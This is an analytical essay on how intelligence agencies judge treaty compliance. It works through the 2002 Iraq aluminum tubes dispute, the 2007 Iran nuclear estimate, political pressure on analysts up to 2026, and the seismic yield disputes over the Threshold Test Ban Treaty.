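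Pressure to excuse a violation is probably harder to prove than pressure to allege one. Officials who exaggerate have to publish a claim that somebody may later disprove, but officials who want to protect an agreement need only ask for more evidence or keep calling the matter a "compliance concern," as careful officials would also do. The laws that require the intelligence director to report directly to Congress on compliance make such delays harder, but they do little to protect a director whom the president can dismiss.

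### Iran and the dismissals of 2025

In January 2019 President Donald Trump publicly attacked his intelligence chiefs after they testified that Iran was still complying with the 2015 nuclear agreement, from which he had withdrawn the United States. *Israel-Iran war exposes danger of Trump valuing loyalty over intelligence* (O'Neill, 2025) recounts a similar clash with larger consequences in Trump's second term, from the viewpoint of a retired CIA executive. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons program he suspended in 2003. When reporters asked Trump about her testimony in June, after Israel attacked Iran, he replied, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon "within weeks" and accused the press of misrepresenting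 her earlier remarks. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites that month.

O'Neill objects that Gabbard offered no new intelligence to justify what he regards as a reversal. Her two statements can both be true, because a country may be able to build a weapon within weeks without having decided to do so. But the second statement helped the president by shifting the emphasis from Iran's intentions to its capabilities. The agencies issued no revised assessment. Trump publicly overruled his analysts, whereas in 2002 the analysts had largely given the administration what it wanted.

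The dismissals are more direct evidence of pressure. In May 2025 Gabbard removed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council, the body that prepares National Intelligence Estimates. The council had recently contradicted the White House's claim that Venezuela's government directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said that the two officials had themselves politicized intelligence, but published no evidence. The dismissals were a remedy if that accusation was true, but otherwise they showed other analysts that they could lose their jobs for an unwelcome judgment.

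Some analysts seem to have drawn that lesson. *'Little lily pads'*, published in The Straits Times shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, cites two former officials and one current official who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The officials did not name the topics, so outsiders cannot check whether they include compliance judgments. The report also quotes Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst whom the administration dismissed from the National Security Council staff in 2025. She makes the same case in *What They Want to Hear*, an August 2026 essay in Homeland Security News Wire, so the two publications are not fully independent evidence.

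The council also lost much of its role in producing joint assessments. According to The Straits Times, officials said the CIA had stopped writing them with the council amid a feud with Gabbard's office, though a CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in the council's work. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and her successor, Jay Clayton, took office in August. A longer extract from the Straits Times report, in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, cites an official who said the CIA had recently begun to co-author some assessments again. Five current and former officials said that none of the council's assessments had dealt with the war in Iran, according to UA.News' *US intelligence sharing on Iran slows down*. The intelligence director's office replied that the council's output was close to its historical level. That does not answer the complaint,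 because the number of finished assessments doesn't show which subjects analysts chose to avoid.

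## Disagreement between agencies and the aluminum tubes

The October 2002 estimate's claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program rested mainly on Iraq's attempt to buy aluminum tubes. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a cylinder called a rotor. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employ many of America's centrifuge experts, thought Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. The estimate recorded the department's objection, which was almost certainly right.

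### The order and the rocket

In 2000 Iraq's military procurement agency set out to buy 60,000 aluminum tubes. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003) traces the order from a Baghdad trader to a company in Jordan, then to an Australian broker and a Chinese factory. The broker says he found the order on an aluminum industry website. Jordan seized the first shipment of about 2,000 tubes in 2001. David Albright had worked with the UN's nuclear inspectors in the 1990s and publicly challenged the CIA over the tubes in 2002, so he was a party to the dispute. But the WMD Commission, the official inquiry led by Silberman and Robb, later supported his main technical points in its *Case Study* of Iraq.

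Sanctions barred Iraq from importing the tubes this way, whatever their purpose. The CIA's leading analyst on the question, an engineer who had worked in the American centrifuge program until it closed in 1985, concluded that the tubes were centrifuge rotors. The table compares the tubes with their possible uses, based on measurements from Albright.

| | Tubes Iraq sought | Iraq's 81-mm rocket | Aluminum centrifuges of the 1950s | Iraq's carbon-fiber centrifuge, by 1991 |
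|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm, cut to 868 | Under 500 mm | 614 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 70 to 100 mm | About 148 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | About 1 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | Various aluminum alloys | Carbon fiber |

The rocket was a copy of an Italian one, and Iraq had declared it to inspectors in 1996. The Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002), a secret note of September 13, 2002, says that inspectors had counted more than 66,000 tubes of the same alloy and dimensions at the rocket factory. To turn one of these tubes into a rotor of the 1950s type, Iraq would have had to cut it to less than half its length and shave off more than two-thirds of the wall's thickness.

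The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) considered the alloy suspiciously strong for a rocket. But according to the WMD Commission, Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries made rockets from it. The United States also used it in a rocket fired from helicopters.

The agencies also disagreed about the tubes' coating. Iraq wanted the tubes anodized, that is, coated with a hard protective layer of oxide. The MID Supplement's *Iraq* (2001), a DIA article, said the layer would protect a rotor from corrosive uranium gas. Energy's experts answered that bare aluminum resists the gas and that anodizing might cause problems in a centrifuge. Rockets had a clearer need for the coating, since thousands of Iraq's earlier, uncoated tubes had corroded in outdoor storage.

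### The tolerances

The CIA's strongest evidence was the precision Iraq demanded. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its specified size. DIA analysts thought a tolerance of 0.1 millimeters in wall thickness was too tight for a rocket, and the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, also considered the tolerances too tight. But the center did not know the tolerances of the Iraqi rocket, the Italian original or comparable American rockets.

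The Department of Energy agreed that the tolerances seemed too tight for a rocket. But it pointed out that they were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges, and that a tube doesn't need a precise surface if it is going to be machined down. Inexperienced engineers also often specify more precision than they need when they copy foreign equipment.

Early in 2003 IAEA inspectors found the Iraqi who had set the tubes' tolerances. He told them a rocket had stuck in its launch tube and blown up, and that he also wanted better accuracy. The Iraq Survey Group later heard that engineers had tightened the specifications because a demanding boss wanted quick results and they were afraid of being blamed. But the group found that Iraq had accepted cruder homemade tubes for the same rockets just before the war, so it evidently did not need the extra precision.

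The CIA was therefore right to find the tolerances strange for a rocket. But they were also strange for a centrifuge, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1 and they should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

### Why the CIA's case was not absurd

Energy Department experts argued that Iraq would never go back to aluminum centrifuges, because its carbon-fiber machine had four to five times the capacity of one built from these tubes. CIA analysts replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that aluminum centrifuges were the only kind it had made without extensive foreign help. The CIA analysts had a fair point, because before 1991 most experts had expected Iraq to use modern centrifuges and had missed its obsolete calutrons.

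Still, Iraq had dropped its aluminum design in 1989 without ever putting uranium gas into it. The head of the old centrifuge program, Mahdi Obeidi, had secretly kept about 200 drawings of centrifuge components, which he handed to the Americans after the invasion. He told Albright he would have returned to the proven designs.

The size of the order was also evidence that the tubes were not for centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these inefficient machines to make one bomb a year, but it eventually sought enough tubes for more than 100,000. A centrifuge plant would also have needed bearings, casings and end caps in similar numbers, and nobody had detected Iraq buying them.

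Analysts should have given the most weight to the tubes' exact match with the rocket. The match was to be expected if Iraq wanted rocket parts, but if it wanted centrifuge rotors, the match had to be either a remarkable coincidence or a disguise. CIA analysts came to favor disguise and called the rocket a cover story, which in effect allowed them to count the best evidence for rockets as evidence for centrifuges. Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, later said that such a cover would have been little use, because Iraq had trouble importing anything.

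### Tests of the wrong question

The CIA asked Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy laboratory, whether tubes of this diameter could enrich uranium. The laboratory answered that they could, but not well. A contractor then spun a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the estimate cited this as a rough indication that the tubes would work as rotors.

Tests at higher speeds in January 2003 made the dispute worse. A former senior official told the WMD Commission that they were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline." The contractor's first results suggested that the tubes were too weak, but the CIA objected that the contractor had not separated failures of the tubes from failures of the test equipment. After the contractor sent corrected data, the CIA concluded that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions per minute. The Energy Department did not accept that the data showed this.

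A successful spin test would have done little to settle what the tubes were for, because every agency already agreed that Iraq could make rotors from them. An alloy strong enough for a rocket motor may well survive spinning, even if the buyer only wants rockets. A comparison with the Italian rocket would have been far more informative. A CIA officer suggested getting the rocket's specifications, but the agency turned him down in early September 2002, on the grounds that it already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

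### How the objections traveled

The Department of Energy had published the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket in an August 2001 report. The two main rocket analysts at the Army's center said they never received it, and they judged the tubes' walls too thick for a rocket. Their judgment made the CIA more confident. The government also had a standing committee of nuclear specialists, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, but an official told Albright that it never evaluated the tubes.

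Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* says that Energy's analysts were "effectively shut out of the process." George Tenet, the CIA's director, disagreed. In a memoir passage excerpted by National Review, he writes that the CIA tested its theory by having experienced Oak Ridge experts form a "red team," a group meant to challenge a judgment. He also complains that Energy's representative in the discussions was not a technical expert.

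A CIA paper written before the estimate shows how a summary can weaken an objection without omitting it. The paper said that "some" in the intelligence agencies, who included the government's main centrifuge specialists, thought conventional weapons a more likely use. It then said that the "national experts on conventional military systems" considered this highly unlikely, but those experts were the Army analysts who did not know the rocket's dimensions.

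When the agencies met to agree on the estimate, the DIA, the National Security Agency and the agency that interprets satellite images sided with the CIA. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. In a note quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, the bureau cited the Energy Department's assessment, the huge quantity of tubes, the way Iraq tested them and the "atypical lack of attention to operational security."

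The president's one-page version also included a dissent from the State Department's bureau, which judged that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort." The CIA continued to tell senior officials that the agencies disagreed, though it presented the rocket explanation as a likely cover story.

The public heard much less about the disagreement. On September 8, 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "really only suited for nuclear weapons programs." Newspapers reported the dissent later that month. In February 2003 Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that "most US experts" thought the tubes were for centrifuges, and attributed the other view to "other experts, and the Iraqis themselves." He was right about most agencies, but according to Albright, nearly all the centrifuge specialists who had studied the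 matter disagreed with the CIA. On March 7, before the invasion, the IAEA reported finding no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets. The White House did not release excerpts of the estimate until that July, according to AP's *U.S. Releases Part of CIA Report on Iraq*.

### Energy's other judgment

The Department of Energy rejected the tubes argument but still agreed with most agencies that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. It relied on the remaining evidence, which included Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the reassembly of its old nuclear staff, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The WMD Commission found this evidence very thin. The department conceded that nothing showed the magnets were for a nuclear program, and no other agency gave the uranium reports much weight.

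Those reports depended on forged documents. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. The State Department's bureau warned other agencies in October 2002 that it doubted the documents, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. Some later reports, including a CIA analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration, also omitted the bureau's doubts about the uranium claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

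A former senior intelligence officer told the WMD Commission that Energy's position had "made sense politically but not substantively." The Energy analyst who attended the meetings denied that anyone had pressed the department to agree, but he admitted that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting."

Every agency but one concluded that the program had been revived, but for different reasons. Most relied on the tubes, while Energy reached the same conclusion despite rejecting the tubes as evidence. Because Energy sided with the majority, a reader who counted votes would have seen only one dissenter, the State Department's bureau, which had no centrifuge experts of its own.

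### Going around the agencies

The objections about the tubes went through channels where the CIA could answer them. On Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda, a small Pentagon group bypassed those channels, a practice called stovepiping. Douglas Feith, by then the under secretary of defense for policy, had staff members reread raw intelligence reports for signs of cooperation. They briefed Tenet in August 2002 and White House aides the next month. They treated a meeting in Prague between a September 11 hijacker and an Iraqi intelligence officer as established, although the CIA had not been able to confirm it. When they briefed Tenet, they left out a slide criticizing how the intelligence agencies assessed such reports, but they showed it to the White House aides.

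Feith maintained that his staff were criticizing intelligence, as policymakers should, rather than producing it. He believed the CIA had dismissed signs of cooperation because it assumed that a secular dictator would not work with religious extremists. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found the group's work lawful and authorized but inappropriate, because it gave officials alternative assessments without making clear how far they departed from the agencies' consensus.

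The case of the aluminum tubes supports Feith's general point that agencies need outside challenge. But a challenge can correct an error only if the people who know the evidence can reply, and Tenet did not get that chance because of the missing slide. Public correction was also slow. Levin (2004) said in a July speech, *Senate Intelligence Committee Report*, that the CIA had only just given him an unclassified answer on whether it believed the meeting had taken place.

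### Do agencies see what serves them?

Political scientists often quote the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit," and the usual example is the Air Force in the 1950s. It wanted more bombers and missiles of its own, so high estimates of Soviet forces suited it. In the mid-1950s, American estimates projected several hundred Soviet heavy bombers within a few years, but the Soviets built fewer than 200. Fears of a "missile gap" followed. By September 1961 satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and a National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers at 10 to 25. Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50. The true number was probably around four.

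The Army and Navy had given much lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers in 1960. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but low numbers also suited them because they competed with the Air Force for money. Self-interest can therefore help explain which way an agency leans without showing that it is wrong. The Air Force may also have been sincere. Its officers knew how they would build a missile force and could easily have assumed that Soviet generals would do the same, which would be mirror imaging. Other agencies had also accepted the high bomber projections, although they had no bombers to buy.

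The Air Force's 1961 dissent is better evidence of self-interest than its earlier estimates, because by then every agency had the same photographs, though clouds and incomplete coverage still left room for honest doubt. Kahl (2024) argues in a master's thesis, *Missing the Forest for the Trees*, that political context matters as well as an agency's own incentives. She examines six cases of divided agencies, including the bomber and missile gaps, and finds that on questions related to war, agencies with unpopular conclusions tend to rely on things they can count or measure. The Energy Department's use of the tubes' dimensions fits that pattern.

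Budgets explain little of the tubes dispute. The Army's rocket analysts had nothing obvious to gain from concluding that the tubes were for centrifuges, and their mistake is easily explained by what they didn't know. The CIA's position was more awkward, because its officers had helped seize the tubes in Jordan and would have looked foolish if they had intercepted rocket parts. The Department of Energy rejected the centrifuge explanation on technical grounds, but it accepted that Iraq had revived its nuclear program partly to avoid standing out, according to its own analyst.

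### When a minority deserves more weight

Counting agencies is misleading when some of them rely on others. Suppose rotors and rockets start out equally likely, the CIA is right about such questions 70 percent of the time, and Energy is right 90 percent of the time. If the CIA says rotors and Energy says rockets, the probability of rotors is about 21 percent. If three more equally reliable agencies independently reach the CIA's view, the probability rises to 77 percent. If they only defer to the CIA, it should stay at 21 percent. The State Department's bureau largely deferred to Energy on the engineering, so its agreement on that point should not have counted as a second expert opinion either.

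An official reading the estimate needed to know which agencies had examined the tubes for themselves, and what each knew about rockets and centrifuges. The dissent notes helped only if the official read them closely and asked questions. Even with the notes in the estimate, the CIA did not have to explain why the tubes had the same dimensions as a rocket Iraq had already declared.

The dissenters seem to have been more persuasive when they could argue in person. In late September 2002, Peter Zimmerman, a scientist on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, helped organize two secret briefings where both sides presented their evidence. Albright reports that many on the committee came away thinking the tubes were more likely for rockets. Most members of Congress heard little of that debate before they voted on the war in October.

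## The 2007 estimate of Iran and the question of overcorrection

On December 3, 2007, the White House released the main conclusions of a new National Intelligence Estimate on Iran. Two years earlier, US intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. The new estimate opened with their judgment, made with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003. Critics suspected that analysts who had falsely accused Iraq had become too reluctant to accuse Iran.

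### The two judgments

The released text, *Iran* (2007), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), includes a comparison with the 2005 estimate. The table summarizes that comparison.

| | May 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions | High confidence that Iran is determined to develop nuclear weapons despite international pressure, though it is not immovable | High confidence that Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, moderate confidence that it had not restarted by mid-2007, and moderate-to-high confidence that it is at least keeping the option open |
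| Likely timing | A weapon is unlikely before the early to middle 2010s | Iran will probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015 |
| Earliest date for enough bomb material | The end of the decade, if Iran speeds up | Late 2009, but this is very unlikely |

The agencies had changed their judgment of what Iran was doing, but had barely changed their estimate of when it could have a bomb. Both could be true because a footnote to the opening sentence defined the "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, plus any secret conversion and enrichment of uranium, and so left out the enrichment that Iran had declared to the IAEA. Iran had resumed that declared work in January 2006 and was installing centrifuges at a plant in Natanz. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and making the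 material takes longer than designing the weapon.

The halt did not mean that Iran was complying with its obligations either. In November 2003 the IAEA had charged Iran with repeatedly failing to report nuclear material and activities. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but Iran continued.

Many readers read only the estimate's opening clause. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory." President Bush complained that the Europeans, Russians and Chinese lost interest in new sanctions, although the Security Council passed two more binding resolutions on Iran in 2008. His administration had aimed its campaign at Iran's declared enrichment, which the agencies had never said had stopped. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) found the footnote more instructive than the main judgments and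 called it a "bombshell."

### New intelligence in 2007

*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Gregory Treverton, 2013), a study for the CIA, reconstructs how the agencies reached their conclusion. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, received a nearly final draft in early June 2007. By his account, its judgments were essentially those of 2005. But the agencies had begun to receive significant new intelligence that they had not yet evaluated, so Fingar postponed the estimate, which annoyed people who were waiting for it.

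The analysts then reassessed the old and new evidence in light of each other. They worried that Iran had planted the new information. In Fingar and Bruno's *Fingar*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Fingar said that three teams had checked for deception and all had ruled it out, and that the information came from more than one source. An annex to the estimate set out other explanations for the new information, and a separate staff reviewed the draft. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, recalled keeping two of the estimate's authors in his office for several afternoons and telling them to prove their case.

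Some of these checks were new since the Iraq estimate. The agencies that collect intelligence now had to submit formal assessments of how credible their sources were. In *Remarks and Q&A by the Deputy Director of National Intelligence For Analysis*, Fingar (2008) said that the old system had pushed for consensus and settled questions by a show of hands that included people who knew little about the subject. Under the new system, officials up to the president heard about disagreements early. The Iran estimate's main judgments included a disagreement about whether the halt covered Iran's entire weapons program. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that it did, because of gaps in the intelligence.

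Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. James Phillips's critique for the Heritage Foundation, *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (2008), objected that the published summary left out the evidence behind the reversal. Most of what is known about how the estimate was drafted comes from the people who drafted it.

### The charge of overcorrection

Bush later wondered whether the agencies had tried so hard not to repeat their mistake over Iraq that they underestimated Iran. *Cloak and stagger*, in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the agencies were "still smarting" from Iraq and had understated the threats from both Iran and Syria, where Israel had bombed a secret reactor in September 2007.

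Fingar rejected such criticism in *It's Complicated* (The American Interest, 2013). He had represented the State Department's intelligence bureau in 2002, when it disagreed with other agencies about Iraq's nuclear program but made the same mistakes they did about chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that this experience made him especially careful about Iran, but maintained that the judgment had changed because of the new evidence.

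The June draft is the best support for his account. The Iraq inquiries had finished more than two years earlier and the new procedures were already in use, yet the analysts were about to repeat the alarming judgment of 2005, so any caution they had learned from Iraq had not been enough to change it. The draft doesn't rule out a subtler bias. Analysts afraid of making another false accusation might have accepted evidence that cleared Iran more readily than evidence that incriminated it.

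The agencies declared with high confidence that Iran's military had been working to develop nuclear weapons until 2003, which Iran denied. If they had been generally reluctant to make accusations, they should have softened this finding too. The finding also makes Iranian deception somewhat less likely, because someone in Tehran forging evidence to clear Iran would have had little reason to confirm the earlier program.

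The agencies' high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program is harder to assess. *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2008) found it especially notable because the WMD Commission had reported in March 2005 that intelligence on Iran had wide gaps. Either the new sources were very good or the agencies were again overconfident.

Other critics thought the bias was in the earlier judgments. The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the CIA's proliferation specialists had long tended to assume that the countries they watched were building nuclear weapons. If he is right, a shift away from accusation in 2007 could have been a correction rather than an overcorrection.

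### What later evidence showed

The best public check on the 2007 estimate is the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). The agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place later but were not part of a coordinated effort. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills and technology, and it had no credible sign of any such work after 2009.

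These findings support the main judgment of 2007, but they fit the footnote less well. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had modeled a nuclear explosive device on computers between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations incomplete and fragmented. The footnote counted weapon design as part of the weapons program, so a little of the work that the American agencies thought had stopped was apparently still going on when they wrote the estimate. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had good reason to be cautious about whether everything had halted.

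The IAEA's assessment is not a fully independent check. The agency relied partly on information from unnamed member states, and some of that information may have been the same intelligence the Americans used. Iran denied that a coordinated program had ever existed. At Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected explosives tests, Iran altered or demolished buildings after the agency asked to visit in 2012. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in "Final" Report on Iran's Alleged Weapons Work* criticized the agency for merely repeating its 2011 evidence on most of the twelve disputed issues.

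In April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented an archive of nuclear documents that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. He said the archive described a plan, known as AMAD, to build five warheads, and that Iran had continued the work after 2003 in another form under the same leader, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The IAEA had already received information that Iran fully recorded the AMAD work when it stopped in late 2003, and that Fakhrizadeh later established a new defense research organization.

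The archive is strong evidence of a serious program before 2003, and it suggests that Iran meant to preserve what it had learned. It would contradict the 2007 estimate only if the later work amounted to a renewed program to build a weapon rather than the scattered activities the IAEA described. Netanyahu was urging the United States to abandon the 2015 nuclear agreement when he summarized the archive, so his summary should be treated with more caution than the documents.

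None of this tests the agencies' explanation of the halt. They judged with high confidence that Iran had stopped mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure after the exposure of its secret nuclear work. Henry Kissinger pointed out that the United States had just overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, which may have frightened Iran's leaders more than inspectors did.

American intelligence chiefs repeated the estimate's main conclusion for years, and it was still at issue in the 2025 dispute between Trump and Gabbard. But an agency adds little evidence for its own judgment by repeating it.

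### Right but badly framed

John Bolton, Bush's former ambassador to the United Nations, asked why the halt came first if it was not the estimate's most important point. Treverton thinks the main conclusion has held up, but he calls Bolton's criticism "overheated but not wrong." Readers deciding how worried to be about Iran needed to learn at once that enrichment was continuing and would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. The main judgments mentioned enrichment further down and never explained why it mattered so much.

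The heads of the agencies had put the halt first because it was the biggest change since 2005, and their new standards required them to draw attention to changes. They were also writing for officials who knew the subject, because they had decided on November 27 not to publish any of the estimate. Bush overruled them a few days later, partly because he expected a leak. His national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, felt unable to rewrite the text because Congress would have compared the public version with the secret one, and the public paper on Iraq in 2002 had shown the trouble that differences could cause.

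Fingar told Bruno that he would have kept the same judgments but framed them differently if he had expected them to be published. He would have explained that a country needs bomb material, a working device and a means of delivery, and that Iran had stopped work only on the device. He insisted that nobody had expected a release, but the Federation of American Scientists noted that Congress had asked for an unclassified summary, so somebody should have foreseen the possibility.

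Fingar himself later exaggerated the change. In a lecture quoted in emptywheel's *Thomas Fingar on the Politics of NIE/NIAs* (2009), he said that before 2007 the agencies had seen no chance of deterring Iran and thought only force could stop it. But the 2005 estimate had explicitly stated that the agencies did not judge Iran to be immovable.

Overcorrection is therefore easier to find in the estimate's presentation than in its judgment. After Iraq, the agencies resolved to highlight changes in their judgments and to keep public versions of estimates faithful to the secret ones. Both rules were sensible, but here they helped produce a text that many people read as clearing Iran.

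### Blame and learning

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, argue that blame drives agencies back and forth between missing threats and giving false alarms. When critics attack an agency for missing a threat, it lowers its threshold for issuing a warning. It then gives too many false alarms and loses credibility, so it raises the threshold and risks another miss. Each shift trades one error for the other without making the agency more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers add that blame encourages analysts to write so vaguely that nobody can prove them wrong.

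They illustrate the trade-off with curves that they call "purely speculative." Nobody inside or outside the agencies knew how accurate the analysts were. The theory gives a reason to suspect that analysts overcorrect after any scandal, but it cannot show that they did so in a particular judgment.

Accountability for results need not have this effect. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, by Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who were held accountable for their work did better than those who were not, and holding them accountable for getting it right improved their accuracy. Compliance analysts get much slower feedback. The IAEA's assessment came eight years after the Iran estimate, and it still left room for argument.

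Distinguishing overcorrection from learning requires data on both false accusations and missed violations. If an agency makes fewer false accusations after a scandal but misses more violations, it has only become more reluctant to accuse, whereas if both errors fall, it has learned something. Telling which has happened requires many judgments with known outcomes, including outcomes for the states that the agency cleared.

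For a single estimate, the drafts and source reviews are more useful. They can show whether the conclusion changed before or after new evidence arrived, and whether analysts examined welcome and unwelcome evidence with equal care. An agency could also give the file, with the country's name removed, to analysts who had no part in the earlier failure. According to Fingar, the conclusion about Iran changed only after the new evidence arrived. Nobody has shown publicly whether a report that Iran had restarted its program would have had to pass the same three checks for deception.

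## Ambiguous rules and technical signals mistaken for cheating

Even unbiased analysts can make a false accusation if the treaty is unclear or if they misread an instrument. Seismology has produced the best-documented examples, because governments have argued for decades about how to interpret small tremors near nuclear test sites.

### Noncompliance without cheating

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes, a former chief lawyer at the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former senior Air Force official, argued that states generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, since they helped write them and chose to join. They thought states usually fall short because the text is unclear, because they have limited capacity to do what the treaty requires, or because large changes take time. They accepted that some governments cheat on purpose, but considered this the exception. They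 therefore preferred clarifying the rules and helping states comply to punishing violations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention later provided an example of limited capacity and delay. Russia and the United States both missed its final deadline of 2012 for destroying their declared stockpiles, though neither was hiding those stocks. Russia had been short of money, and the Americans had spent years arguing about how to destroy the weapons safely.

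In reply, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. A "deep" agreement makes a state give up something it wants, so the temptation to cheat is greater and the threat of punishment matters more. If they are right, a good record under undemanding treaties is little evidence of how often states would cheat under a demanding one. An analyst should ask how much the state would gain by breaking the rule before assuming that a lapse is innocent.

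### Soviet tests and the Nevada formula

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but they set no figure for "slight."

American stations could not measure the yield of a Soviet test directly. They recorded its seismic waves, and analysts worked back from the magnitude to the yield. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale on which each whole step means ten times as much ground motion. The analysts used a formula of this kind:

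magnitude = constant + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Americans knew the true yields of their own tests, so they had fitted the formula to explosions in Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot and absorbs part of the waves. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on older, colder rock that weakens them less, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude there.

Suppose the constant is 4.10 for Nevada and 4.45 for Kazakhstan, a bias of 0.35. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons then has a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets about 440 kilotons. The bias inflates every estimate by the same factor, 10^(0.35 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.9. If the analyst corrects for only 0.20 of the 0.35, the legal test still looks like a violation, at about 240 kilotons.

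The American government corrected for the difference in geology, but many seismologists outside government thought the correction was too small. In January 1984 President Ronald Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, though he conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. He repeated the charge in later reports. In *Yields of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions from Seismic Surface Waves* (1984), Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes of Columbia University checked the charge using a different kind of seismic wave. Surface waves travel through shallower rock, so the hot rock deep beneath Nevada affects them much less. Sykes and Cifuentes estimated yields consistent with Soviet compliance.

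The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reached a similar conclusion in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988). Some estimates for individual Soviet tests exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, but measurement error would produce such results even if every test was legal. If a country tests at exactly the limit, and errors in either direction are equally likely, half the estimates will be above it. The office found that the estimates as a whole were consistent with the Soviet Union observing the limit, though they were too imprecise to rule out a single test of, say, 200 kilotons.

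In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union held a joint experiment, with one nuclear explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. Scientists from both countries took measurements at both sites. They used cables in holes near each device to record how fast the shock wave moved through the surrounding rock, which gave them an estimate of the yield that did not depend on the deeper geology. Comparing this estimate with the seismic magnitude supported a larger correction for the Soviet site.

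The treaty had always provided for an exchange of calibration data, but only after ratification. Michael Krepon, in a post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, recalls that the treaty was stuck in the Senate because of arguments over Soviet cheating. These suspicions therefore delayed the exchange of data that could have tested them. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, and SWP estimates that each country conducted about 300 more underground tests in the meantime.

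### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Reagan's January 1984 report also made an accusation that proved correct. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defenses against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a missile defense. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

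Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed such radars anywhere. But the building closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere, and it pointed toward a gap in their coverage. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to dismantle it.

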